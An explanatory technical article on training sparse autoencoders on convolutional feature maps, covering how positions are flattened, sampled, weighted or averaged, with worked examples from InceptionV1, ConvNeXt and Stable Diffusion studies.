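# Treating spatial positions of convolutional feature maps as training samples for sparse autoencoders

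## What are feature maps and sparse autoencoders?

A convolutional neural network processes an image by applying the same small sets of weights at every position. Each layer outputs a feature map, which is a grid of vectors, one for each position in the image. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what trained networks compute, want to break these vectors into parts a person can recognise, such as a curve or a patch of fur. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds each vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary.

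The usual way to train an SAE on images treats each vector in the grid as an independent sample, even though neighboring vectors depend on overlapping parts of the same image. How much this matters depends on the details of the convolutional network and the SAE.

### Convolution and feature maps

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across an image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. For example, a 5×5 greyscale image that is dark on the left and bright on the right might have the pixel values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 in every row. A 3×3 kernel with the weights −1, 0, 1 in every row fits in three positions across and three down, so the output is a 3×3 grid. At the leftmost position, each row of pixels under the kernel is 0, 0, 1 and contributes 1, for a total of 3. One step to the right, the rows are 0, 1, 1 and the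 total is still 3. After another step, they are 1, 1, 1 and the total is 0. Every row of the output is therefore 3, 3, 0, with high values near the edge between dark and bright and zeros where the brightness is constant.

The convolution used the same nine weights at every position, whereas a fully connected layer from 25 pixels to 9 outputs would need 225. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe convolution as a linear map that computes each output from only a few inputs and reuses the same weights at many locations.

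A real layer has many kernels. Suppose a second kernel has nine weights that are all 1, so it measures brightness, and each row of its output is 3, 6, 9. Stacking the two output grids gives each position two numbers: (3, 3) on the left, (3, 6) in the middle and (0, 9) on the right. Each grid is a channel, the list of numbers at one position is a channel vector, and the whole stack is a feature map with height H, width W and C channels (3, 3 and 2 here). Usage of "feature map" varies, and Dumoulin and Visin use it for each channel's grid separately. The kernels of a layer that takes this stack as input also have depth C and sum over all the channels at once. A nonlinear step normally follows, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

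Two settings control the size of the grid. If the kernel moves two pixels at a time, only its first and third placements remain and the output shrinks to 2×2. Padding works the other way: a ring of zeros around the image gives the kernel more places to sit, and with steps of one pixel the output is 5×5, as large as the input. For an input of side i, a kernel of side k, a step of s and p rings of zeros, Dumoulin and Visin give the output side as

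o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1.

Padding can produce responses to edges that are not in the picture. At the right-hand border of the padded example, the edge kernel covers pixels 1, 1, 0, and in the middle rows it returns −3, its response to an edge from bright to dark.

The stride of a feature map is the distance in input pixels between neighbouring positions. Strides multiply across layers, so two layers that each move their kernels two places at a time produce a feature map with a stride of four. The receptive field of a position is the region of the input image that can affect it, which is 3×3 pixels in the example and far larger after many layers. Because convolution uses the same weights at every position, shifting the input shifts the output by the corresponding amount and changes nothing else. This property is called translation equivariance, and it has exceptions at the borders and for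 shifts that are not multiples of the stride.

The running example is InceptionV1, a network with 22 layers of weights. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it under the name GoogLeNet for that year's ImageNet image recognition contest. Its accuracy is no longer a reason to choose it, but interpretability researchers keep using it because they have already examined so many of its channels one at a time. For an image 224 pixels on a side, its grids are as follows.

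| Stage | Grid | Positions | Channels | Stride (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112×112 | 12,544 | 64 | 2 |
| Later early convolutions | 56×56 | 3,136 | 64 to 192 | 4 |
| mixed3a and mixed3b | 28×28 | 784 | 256 and 480 | 8 |
| mixed4a to mixed4e | 14×14 | 196 | 512 to 832 | 16 |
| mixed5a and mixed5b | 7×7 | 49 | 832 and 1,024 | 32 |

One photograph yields 784 channel vectors at mixed3b, each with 480 numbers. The 480 channels come from four parallel branches: 128 from 1×1 kernels, 192 from 3×3 kernels, 96 from 5×5 kernels, and 64 from a branch that first takes the maximum over a small window.

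### Why researchers look for directions

A vector of 480 numbers can sometimes be interpreted one number at a time. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) reports channels in mixed3b that respond to curves of a particular orientation, and supports this with seven separate lines of argument, including synthetic test images and a hand-written reimplementation of the weights. But it also reports a channel in mixed4e that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images that activate this channel most show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no subtle property common to all of them.

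Channels like this are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A more recent example is channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier, which fires for digital clocks and for cauliflower. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced which channels of the preceding layer drive it. The contribution profiles for clock and cauliflower images had a cosine similarity of only 0.47, where 1 would mean the same profile. They then split the channel into two, removing from each the inputs that mainly served the other concept. One new channel fired for clocks and barely for cauliflower, and the other did the reverse. This difference in inputs is better evidence of polysemanticity than a set of striking images, since a channel that detected some texture common to clocks and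 cauliflower would presumably draw on much the same inputs for both.

If single channels are the wrong unit, the natural replacement is a weighted combination of channels, which is a direction in the C-dimensional space of channel vectors. Olah and colleagues saw why this might be needed when they followed a car detector through InceptionV1. In mixed4c, a single channel detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such channel and spreads the car signal over several channels that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition, the idea that a network can store more features than it has channels by giving them overlapping directions. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular.

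Overlap causes interference, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show when a network can tolerate it. Three features lie in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, measuring the vector along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers the strengths of all three features without error. If all three are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel to zero, so no method could distinguish this case from one where no features are present. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once, which is why sparse autoencoders are called "sparse".

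Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemantic channels. Shi and colleagues point out that two features on perpendicular directions, rotated 45 degrees from the channel axes, also make both channels respond to both features, even though the features do not outnumber the channels. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, likewise still class superposition as a hypothesis, and cite work in which polysemantic units appear although the features do not outnumber the neurons. Under either explanation, the method has to look for directions. If superposition occurs, there may be more directions than channels, and principal component analysis, which returns at most C directions, would then miss some.

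### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes a channel vector x with C numbers and passes it through two steps. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, who worked on language models, these are

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset, multiplies by a matrix with M rows, where M is usually several times C, and sets negative values to zero. The result, z, is the code, a list of M coefficients. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each coefficient by its column of W_dec and adds the results. These columns are called atoms, and together they form the dictionary. If coefficient 17 is 2.5 and all the others are zero, the reconstruction x̂ is 2.5 times atom 17, plus the offset.

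Older sparse coding methods solve a separate optimisation problem to find each vector's code. An SAE's encoder uses a single matrix multiplication and a threshold, which takes much less computation but is generally less exact. On a feature map, the same encoder runs at every position. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes in its appendix that this amounts to a 1×1 convolution, a shared linear map applied to each position separately. An SAE applied this way is a per-position SAE.

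With more atoms than dimensions, good reconstruction is easy and proves little, so training has to reward sparse codes as well. The classic loss for one sample is

ℓ(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and λ sets the price of using them. One would rather charge for the number of nonzero coefficients, but that count is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The L1 penalty is a stand-in, and it has a cost. Suppose x is exactly a times a single atom of length 1. The best coefficient minimises (a − z)² + λz, and the solution is z = a − λ/2, so the coefficient always comes out too small. There is also a loophole: the SAE could shrink all its coefficients and lengthen its atoms to compensate, lowering the penalty with no gain in sparsity. Most L1 designs close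 it by holding the atoms at length 1.

TopK drops the L1 penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone. The encoder keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues found that this gave better reconstruction than the L1 version at the same sparsity. It also leaves no λ to tune. According to Barez and colleagues, the L1 version is now used mainly as a baseline. A variant, BatchTopK, keeps the B·k largest coefficients across a batch of B samples, so a crowded image patch can use more than k and a patch of empty sky fewer.

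Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained L1 autoencoders on InceptionV1, a convolutional network, using for mixed3b only the 96 channels of the 5×5 branch and eight atoms per channel. Channel 359 of mixed3b had puzzled earlier researchers because it responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE represented it mainly with three atoms, one for each of the two curves and one that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the L1 penalty, the double atom weakened and the single ones grew stronger, which suggests that the double atom was a failure of the SAE and not something the network uses. Other atoms detected curves at orientations for which no channel existed. Gorton presents these as selected examples, without a systematic test. Good evaluation scores also don't settle whether an SAE has found features the network uses. Shi and colleagues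 cite experiments in which autoencoders whose atoms barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Independent and identically distributed samples

Training minimises the average of the one-sample loss over n samples:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ [ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁ ],  i = 1, …, n.

For feature maps, i runs over every position of every image, after a reshaping step called flattening that turns the grids into one long table of vectors. A thousand photographs at mixed3b give 784,000 samples. No term of the sum involves two samples at once, so shuffling the table leaves L exactly as it was. Which vectors were neighbours, or even came from the same photograph, has no effect on it. (BatchTopK does tie together the samples in a batch, through their joint budget, but it too ignores position.)

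Barez and colleagues write the same loss as an expectation over the distribution of a network's activations. The sum then estimates that expectation. The textbook argument for trusting the estimate makes two separate assumptions, that the samples are independent and that they are identically distributed.

Samples are identically distributed if each comes from the same probability distribution. For mixed3b this would mean that, over many photographs, the channel vectors in the top row have the same distribution as those in the centre. This may not hold, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle and the sky at the top. Samples are independent if the value of one gives no information about any other, that is, if p(xᵢ, xⱼ) = p(xᵢ) p(xⱼ). Independence is more doubtful, because even in the 5×5 example, neighbouring placements of the kernel share six of their nine pixels.

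Either condition can hold without the other. The corner vector of one photograph and the central vector of an unrelated one are independent but may not be identically distributed. If we pick a photograph at random and enter the same vector from it twice, the two entries are identically distributed but completely dependent.

If the distribution of feature vectors changes with position, minimizing the summed loss fits the dictionary to a mixture of all positions, and the best dictionary for that mixture may not be the best for the corners or the centre. Drawing positions at random makes the samples identically distributed, because each comes from the same mixture, but it does not remove the differences between corner and central vectors.

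Dependence between samples doesn't bias the average loss for a fixed set of weights, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations whether or not the terms are correlated. But it can make the average less precise than it would be with the same number of independent samples. For example, if we duplicate the rows in a table of independent samples so that each appears ten times, the average loss for every possible dictionary stays the same, and so does the best dictionary. But an error bar that treats all the rows as independent will be too narrow by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten.

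## How is a feature map turned into training samples?

Flattening a feature map takes only a few lines of code, but it requires choosing how to centre the vectors, which positions to keep and how much weight to give each position. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) describes a small case in full, using ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional classifier that Sharma fine-tuned to distinguish 70 families of aircraft.

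### From grid to table and back

The first step is to run the network on every image and record the output of the chosen layer. Sharma uses the last stage, where each image gives a 7×7 grid with 768 channels. The software stores this array one channel at a time, as 768×7×7, so the channels must be moved to the end before a reshape gives 49 rows of 768 numbers, one row for each grid position. Stacking the rows of N images gives a table with N·H·W rows and C columns, where H and W are the grid's height and width and C is the number of channels.

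Forgetting to move the channels causes an error that is easy to miss. In the earlier 3×3 example, with one channel for edges and one for brightness, correct flattening gives the rows (3, 3), (3, 6) and (0, 9), repeated three times. Without the move, the table still has nine rows and two columns, but its second row is (0, 3), which pairs two edge values from different positions. The first four rows contain no brightness values. Training would run normally on this table and produce meaningless atoms.

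Sharma then centres the table by subtracting the mean of the training rows, and uses the same mean for the validation and test images. In the 3×3 example the mean row is (2, 6), so the centred rows are (1, −3), (1, 0) and (−2, 3). The SAE then doesn't have to model an offset that every vector shares.

Centring can also be done within each image, by subtracting the mean of that image's own vectors. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) does this to remove artefacts that affect a whole image. However, this also removes real content shared across the whole image. For example, a photograph filled evenly with grass has nearly the same vector at every position, so subtracting its mean leaves almost nothing of the grass.

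The rows also need shuffling before training. Each step of gradient descent adjusts the dictionary to a small batch of rows, and at mixed3b a batch of 4,096 consecutive rows would cover just over five photographs. In a shuffled table made from a million photographs, nearly every row in a batch comes from a different photograph. Shuffling doesn't change the loss over the whole table, but it makes the individual steps less noisy.

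Sharma's 8,000 training images give 392,000 rows. Sharma split the images before flattening, so no image contributes rows to both the training and test tables. An SAE with 8,192 atoms, trained for 100 passes over these rows, explained 99.8% of the variance on the test images. However, good reconstruction proves little when the SAE has over ten times as many atoms as the feature map has channels.

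After training, the encoder turns the table of vectors into a table of codes, with one column per atom. Flattening is reversible: if we count from zero, position (i, j) of image n went to row

r = (n·H + i)·W + j.

Inverting this formula returns each coefficient to its original position, so each column of the code table becomes N heat maps of size H by W. For instance, one of Sharma's atoms is active mainly at the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s, and sometimes near the engines. The maps are only seven cells on a side, and Sharma lists this coarseness as a limitation of the method.

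Decoded vectors can also be put back in the grid to experiment on the classifier. Sharma sets one atom's coefficient to zero, either at the single position where the atom is most active or at all 49 positions at once, then decodes the result and runs the rest of the network on the modified grid.

### The bag of features

Researchers flattened feature maps before they trained SAEs on them. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, stacked the positions of several images into a table V and approximated it as a product of two smaller ones:

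V ≈ S P.

Each row of P is a direction with C numbers, and each row of S gives how much of each direction to use at one position. The method, non-negative matrix factorisation, allows no negative entries in P or S, so directions cannot cancel each other out. This suits layers that end in a ReLU.

P serves as the dictionary and S as the codes. The main difference from an SAE is size, since Collins and colleagues used only a few directions, while an SAE has thousands. They call the table a "bag of features" because the order of its rows does not affect the factorisation. They reshape the columns of S into heat maps as described above.

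They tested the method on sets of 5 to 41 photographs of the same subject, using the deepest convolutional layer of the classifier VGG-19. For one set of gymnastics photographs, a single direction covered most of the gymnast's body. Two directions separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. The factorisation does not reward neighbouring positions for having similar coefficients, so these connected regions must come from the activations.

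The regions did not always match the objects. A standard score divides the area shared by the predicted region and the labelled object by the total area they cover. Using a single direction and a step that sharpened the outlines, Collins and colleagues scored 76% on elephants, where the best of three specialised methods scored 75%, but 51% on the Taj Mahal, where the best scored 91%.

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, justify pooling the positions on the grounds that a convolutional network shares its weights, so the vector at each position results from the same processing of a different part of the image. They note that these parts are "correlated receptive fields", but their method, ICE, does not account for the correlation.

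ICE works on the last feature map of a network such as ResNet-50, and there the order of the positions really is irrelevant to the classifier. The network averages the vectors over all positions and applies a linear map, so the score for a class is

score = mean(x) · w + b.

If we replace each x by its factorised form, direction k contributes its average coefficient times the fixed number pₖ · w, where pₖ is row k of P. The part of x that the factorisation missed adds a remainder. Swapping two positions does not change these averages. At mixed3b, a swap would change the prediction, because later layers have 3×3 and 5×5 kernels that depend on which vectors are next to each other. The bag of features therefore keeps everything the classifier uses at the last feature map, but may lose some of what the network uses at earlier ones.

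Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate factorisation for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 5 to 50 directions, and compared three methods. Principal component analysis preserved the classifier's predictions best, and non-negative factorisation did almost as well. Clustering, which gives each vector exactly one direction, did worst. In their experiments, people found the non-negative directions easiest to interpret.

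*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses image crops as samples instead of flattening the feature map. It resizes each crop to the network's input size, runs it through the network and averages the resulting feature map into a single vector. It then applies non-negative factorisation to a table with one row per crop. Each vector describes only what is in its crop, because the network processes the crop without the rest of the photograph. This takes more computation, since each crop needs its own run of the network, whereas one run on the full image gives all 49 vectors of a 7×7 grid. Averaging also discards the spatial layout that would give heat maps, so CRAFT has to recover locations by tracing each coefficient back to the pixels. The rows are still not independent, since many crops can come from one photograph.

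ICE uses the same directions at every position, so two identical vectors get identical coefficients wherever they are. Fel and colleagues object that ICE finds concepts tied to a location, so that grass at the bottom of an image counts as a different concept from grass at the top. Flattening does not cause this, because ICE could treat the two patches differently only if the network itself gave them different vectors.

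### Choosing positions

A feature map can supply anything from one vector to all of them. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) recorded InceptionV1's activation vector at one random position for each of a million ImageNet photographs. It then arranged the vectors in two dimensions, with similar ones close together, and drew a picture for each region of the resulting map. Because each photograph supplied only one vector, the vectors were as independent of one another as the photographs. The sampling avoided the edges of the feature map because of boundary effects, though the code for reproducing the atlas excludes only the first row and the first column.

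Gorton sampled ten positions from each image. ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images contain about a billion positions at mixed3b, so one round of sampling gives 12.8 million vectors, or 1.3% of the total. Gorton trained on 5 billion vectors and describes this as "approximately 500 epochs", or passes over the data. With 12.8 million vectors per epoch, it would be about 390 epochs. 500 epochs would mean 10 million vectors per epoch, so Gorton may have rounded the number or used fewer images.

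How many positions the SAE trained on, and how often, depends on whether the ten positions were fixed. If Gorton drew them once and stored them, the SAE trained on each of 12.8 million vectors about 390 times and never on the other 98.7% of positions. If Gorton drew new ones on each pass, the same 5 billion samples would average about five per position. The phrase "a dataset of shuffled activations" suggests a stored table, but the paper does not say so outright.

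Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, also used ten positions per photograph for layers mixed4a to mixed4e, but chose the ten vectors with the largest norm. This rule always picks the same ten vectors from a photograph, so training each SAE on about a billion samples means making around 78 passes over the same 12.8 million vectors.

Smaller grids make it practical to keep every position. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) uses all 49 positions of a ConvNeXt feature map for the whole of ImageNet, which gives over 60 million vectors per pass, and trains for 50 passes. Sharma also keeps all 49, but from a dataset 160 times smaller. That leaves 48 training vectors per atom, which are not independent. Sharma had already cropped each photograph to the aircraft, so there was less reason to filter out backgrounds.

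Cywiński and Deja (*SAeUron*, 2025) applied flattening to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates an image by removing noise from it in many steps. At each step, the part of the model they studied produces a 16×16 grid with 1,280 channels. One image for each of 81,600 text prompts, with 50 steps per image and 256 positions per step, gives just over a billion vectors. Storing these vectors at two bytes per number takes about 2.7 terabytes.

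The billion rows are less varied than a billion independent samples would be. Each image appears at 50 stages of its generation, so the rows depend on each other across time as well as space. Most of the prompts also repeat one of 1,600 basic descriptions, with the name of an artistic style added.

| Work | Grid | Vectors kept per feature map | Vectors per pass | Vectors trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
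| Gorton (mixed3b) | 28×28 | 10, larger ones more often | 12.8 million | 5 billion |
| Bozoukov | 14×14 | the 10 largest | 12.8 million | about 1 billion |
| *Archetypal SAE* (ConvNeXt) | 7×7 | all 49 | 63 million | 3.1 billion |
| Sharma | 7×7 | all 49 | 392,000 | 39 million |
| Cywiński and Deja | 16×16 | all 256 | 1.04 billion | 5.2 or 10.4 billion |

How many positions per image are worth keeping depends on how much new information each one adds, which none of these papers measures.

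The researcher also chooses which channels to include as columns of the table. Gorton trained the mixed3b SAE on only the 5×5 branch, assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. This assumption proved wrong when later SAEs were trained on all the branches together. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its weight there, and many were spread widely. An SAE trained on one branch can still find real features, but it will miss those that need the other channels. Bozoukov, writing after this result, trained on whole layers.

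### Sampling by activation size

Gorton drew the ten positions with probability proportional to the size of their activation, not uniformly. The aim was to save computation, since most positions in InceptionV1 produce small activations, for example on backgrounds. This sampling also changes what the SAE learns to reconstruct.

Suppose a feature map has P positions, the vector at position p has magnitude mₚ, and the average magnitude is m̄. The probability of drawing position p is then

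qₚ = mₚ / (P m̄),

and the expected loss of one draw is

Σₚ qₚ ℓ(xₚ) = (1/P) Σₚ (mₚ / m̄) ℓ(xₚ).

Uniform sampling would give the same sum without the factor mₚ / m̄. Drawing large activations more often therefore has the same effect as multiplying each position's loss by its activation magnitude divided by the image's average. Since every image supplies ten draws, an image with weak activations counts as much as one with strong activations.

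Suppose a mixed3b feature map has 100 positions on an object, each with magnitude 10, and 684 on the background, each with magnitude 2. If positions are sampled with probability proportional to magnitude, the object gets 42% of the draws, although it occupies only 13% of the positions.

Squared error already gives more weight to large vectors. A 10% error on a vector five times as long is 25 times as large when squared, so if the SAE's error is the same fraction of the vector everywhere, the object accounts for 79% of the loss under uniform sampling. Sampling by magnitude raises this to 95%. An SAE with a limited number of atoms will then reach a lower loss by using them for variations in objects than for textures in the background.

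The sampling also distorts each atom's firing rate, which is how often it is active. The rate measured on the sampled vectors is the true rate times the average magnitude where the atom fires, divided by m̄. In the example, an atom that fires only on half of the object is active at 6% of positions but in 21% of the draws. An atom that fires only on half of the background is active at 44% of positions but in 29% of the draws. Researchers use firing rates to identify dead atoms, which almost never activate, so a rare background feature could be mistaken for a dead one.

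A standard correction is to multiply the loss of each drawn vector by m̄ / mₚ. These importance weights cancel the extra factor exactly, so the expected loss is again the unweighted average over all positions. In the example, the loss would be multiplied by 0.3 for each object vector and by 1.5 for each background vector.

The correction restores the background's weight in the loss, but fewer draws represent it. Uniform sampling would put 8.7 of the ten draws on the background, while sampling by magnitude puts only 5.8 there. Matching the uniform number would take 15 draws per photograph, which would raise Gorton's 5 billion training vectors to 7.5 billion. The estimate of the total loss still improves, because the object contributes most of the squared error and receives three times as many draws as under uniform sampling. If relative errors are equal everywhere, the estimate's variance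 is about a seventh of what ten uniform draws would give. With the correction, Gorton could probably have kept much of the saving without changing the objective.

When positions are sampled by magnitude, those with very small activations get huge weights, and a vector of zeros, which a ReLU layer can produce, is never sampled. Drawing half of the positions uniformly and half by magnitude solves both problems, because every position then has at least half its uniform probability and no weight is above 2.

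Importance weights cannot correct the bias in Bozoukov's selection, because taking the ten largest of 196 vectors at mixed4a to mixed4e gives the other 186 zero probability of being sampled. Bozoukov reports that the features of the 5×5 branches in mixed4b to mixed4e mostly concern animals. ImageNet contains many animals, but a sample restricted to the strongest activations would also favour features of the main subject, so the result does not establish that these branches are mostly about animals across whole images. Neither Bozoukov nor Gorton trained a second SAE on uniformly drawn vectors, so the effect of the sampling on the learned atoms is unknown.

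Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, adjusted for magnitude in the opposite direction. They trained one dictionary on four parts of the image generator SDXL whose activations differ in size. The part with the largest activations would otherwise dominate the training, so they divided each part's vectors by a number proportional to their average magnitude. Similarly, dividing the vector at each position of a feature map by its own length could help the dictionary describe backgrounds as carefully as objects, but it would also magnify any noise in the faintest vectors.

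### Averaging over positions

The alternative to choosing positions is to average them. *Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) averaged each channel of Stable Diffusion feature maps over the grid and trained SAEs on the resulting vectors of 1,280 numbers. Each image gives one sample, which avoids the dependence between samples from neighbouring positions.

Averaging over positions dilutes features that occupy a small part of the image. On a 16×16 grid, a feature with strength 5 at a single position adds only 0.02 to the average. The averaged vectors are also harder to describe with few atoms. Kim and colleagues allow 32 active atoms for a whole image, while Cywiński and Deja allow an average of 32 at each position, or 8,192 active coefficients over the grid. Many of those coefficients belong to the same atoms, but a scene with several objects could easily need more than 32 different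 ones. An SAE trained on averages is therefore likely to learn atoms for kinds of image instead of parts of images. The examples in *Revelio* fit this, as they include atoms for particular dog breeds such as the Samoyed.

Averaging a feature map over positions can preserve some information about location, although in principle translation equivariance means that it removes all of it. In *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) represented each image by the channel averages in the middle of a denoising network, without training an SAE, and then generated new images with the same averages. The new images shared the layout of the original as well as its textures. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute this to the zeros that pad the borders, whose influence spreads inward in deep layers. This may also explain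 why Kim and colleagues found atoms in the deepest part of Stable Diffusion that respond to objects in similar positions, even after averaging over positions.

Averaging after the encoder avoids most of the dilution. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* encodes each position separately, then averages the codes to get one vector per image for a classifier. The order matters because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Suppose the encoder's output for one atom, before the ReLU, is 4 at one position and −2 at three others. Encoding first gives 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average to 1. Averaging first gives −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the atom is missing from the code.

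Some SAEs instead combine positions inside the encoder. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a variant whose encoder is a convolution over a neighbourhood, so the code at one position can depend on the vectors around it. The decoder still reconstructs each position separately from a shared dictionary. Because the encoder needs each vector's neighbours, training batches must contain whole feature maps or connected pieces of them rather than individually shuffled vectors.

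## Can every position share one dictionary?

A per-position SAE uses the same atoms to reconstruct activations at the corner and the centre of a photograph. This can work even if the two places have different statistics, as long as the network represents a pattern with the same channel vector wherever it appears. Convolution nearly guarantees this, but strides and padding weaken the guarantee.

### The SAE as a pair of 1×1 convolutions

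A 1×1 kernel covers a single position, so a convolution with M such kernels multiplies every channel vector by the same M×C matrix. If the kernels are the rows of W_enc, adding a bias and applying the ReLU gives the SAE's code at every position. The bias is b_enc − W_enc b_pre, which accounts for subtracting b_pre from the input. The decoder is a second 1×1 convolution, with M input channels, C output channels and b_pre as its bias.

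The code at position p is therefore Z[p] = f(X[p]), with the same function f everywhere. Let T_d stand for a shift by d positions, so that (T_d X)[p] = X[p − d]. Encoding the shifted feature map gives

f((T_d X)[p]) = f(X[p − d]) = Z[p − d] = (T_d Z)[p],

which is the original code map, shifted by d. In the earlier 3×3 example, the rows of channel vectors were (3, 3), (3, 6) and (0, 9). An encoder row with weights 1 and −⅓ and no bias turns these into the coefficients 2, 1 and 0. Moving the picture one pixel to the right changes the vectors to (0, 0), (3, 3) and (3, 6), and the coefficients to 0, 2 and 1.

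TopK preserves this property if it runs separately at each position, because each position's k largest coefficients depend only on its own vector. BatchTopK can break it by giving the same patch of fur different codes in different batches, since its selection depends on the rest of the batch. Suppose k is 1 and a batch holds two vectors, so BatchTopK keeps two coefficients in total. A vector whose largest coefficients are 3.5 and 1 gets an empty code if the other vector has 5 and 4, but keeps its 3.5 if the other has 2 and 0.5.

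Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced the method for language models in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. They remove this dependence after training by recording the smallest coefficient that survives in each of many batches and using the average as a fixed threshold. In the example, the smallest surviving coefficients are 4 and 2, so the threshold is 3 and the 3.5 always survives. Each position is then again encoded independently of the others. Without this step, if each feature map were encoded as its own batch, an object entering at the left of the picture could switch off atoms on the right.

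An SAE with a fixed threshold or per-position TopK treats all positions alike, so any difference between positions must come from the photographs or from the network.

### Equivariance and the content of photographs

Whether the vectors at different positions are identically distributed depends on the images as well as on the network's translation equivariance. Suppose photographs were stationary, meaning that shifting all of them by the same distance would leave their statistics unchanged. In an equivariant network, the vector at position p of a photograph is also the vector at position 0 of a shifted copy. The shifted copies would have the same statistics as the originals, so the vectors at every position would have the same distribution.

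Real photographs are not stationary, because skies and subjects usually appear in particular parts of the frame. Feature maps show this effect too. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) averaged the output of individual filters in a traffic-light detector over a test set of road scenes. One filter responded mainly in the top half of the image and another mainly where the street was.

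Shared atoms can survive this. The distribution of vectors at a position is a mixture over kinds of content c:

p(x | position) = Σ_c π_c(position) p(x | c).

Here π_c is how often content c occurs at that position, and p(x | c) is the distribution of vectors the network produces for that content. In an equivariant network, only π_c changes with position. If sky fills 60% of positions in the top row and 5% in the bottom row, the atom for sky is active much more often at the top, but it points in the same direction in both. A dictionary with enough atoms for all the content can work about as well at each position as a dictionary trained on that position alone.

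If the dictionary has too few atoms, it may leave out patterns that occur at only a few positions, such as a texture found only in the four corners, which supply just 0.5% of the vectors at mixed3b. The shared encoder is also slightly wrong at every position. A pale grey patch is more likely to be sky at the top of a photograph than at the bottom, so the ideal threshold for the sky atom would differ between the two, but a per-position SAE uses the same threshold everywhere.

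An SAE for mixed3b with eight atoms per channel has about 3.7 million weights, so a separate SAE for each of the 784 positions would bring the total to 2.9 billion. Each one would also have to learn its own curve detectors from only one vector per photograph. Sharing one dictionary is clearly better if the network represents a curve the same way at every position.

### Strides and aliasing

A one-dimensional convolution with kernel f and stride s computes

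y[t] = Σ_j f[j] x[st − j].

Shifting the input by d pixels replaces x[st − j] with x[st − d − j]. With a stride of 1, the result is y[t − d], the original output shifted by d. With a larger stride, it is y[t − d/s], which exists only if d is a multiple of s. At mixed3b, where the stride is 8 pixels, one shift in eight along each axis meets this condition, or one in 64 across both axes. At mixed5b, where the stride is 32 pixels, one in 1,024 does.

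For other shifts, the output can change a lot. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window. Pooling the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in windows of two with a stride of two gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the signal by one gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Pooling the original signal with a stride of one would give 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and a stride of two keeps every second value of this, starting from the first value for the original signal and from the second for the shifted one. This is called aliasing, where samples taken too far apart misrepresent a pattern that varies quickly between them.

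Zhang proposes blurring the values before discarding any. Averaging each value with its neighbours, using weights ¼, ½ and ¼, turns one output into 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the other into 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The two outputs are now much closer, though still not the same.

Zhang measured the effect in a VGG classifier on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Pixels shifted off one side of the image re-entered on the other, so borders had no effect. Every layer before the first subsampling was perfectly equivariant. After it, equivariance was exact only for shifts by multiples of two, and the required multiple doubled with each further subsampling. Two random shifts of the same image received the same label 88.1% of the time, and the strongest blur raised this to 98.1%. Training the network on shifted images without blurring raised it to 96.6%. On ImageNet, blurring improved ResNet-50's consistency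 by up to 2.1 percentage points and its accuracy by up to 0.9.

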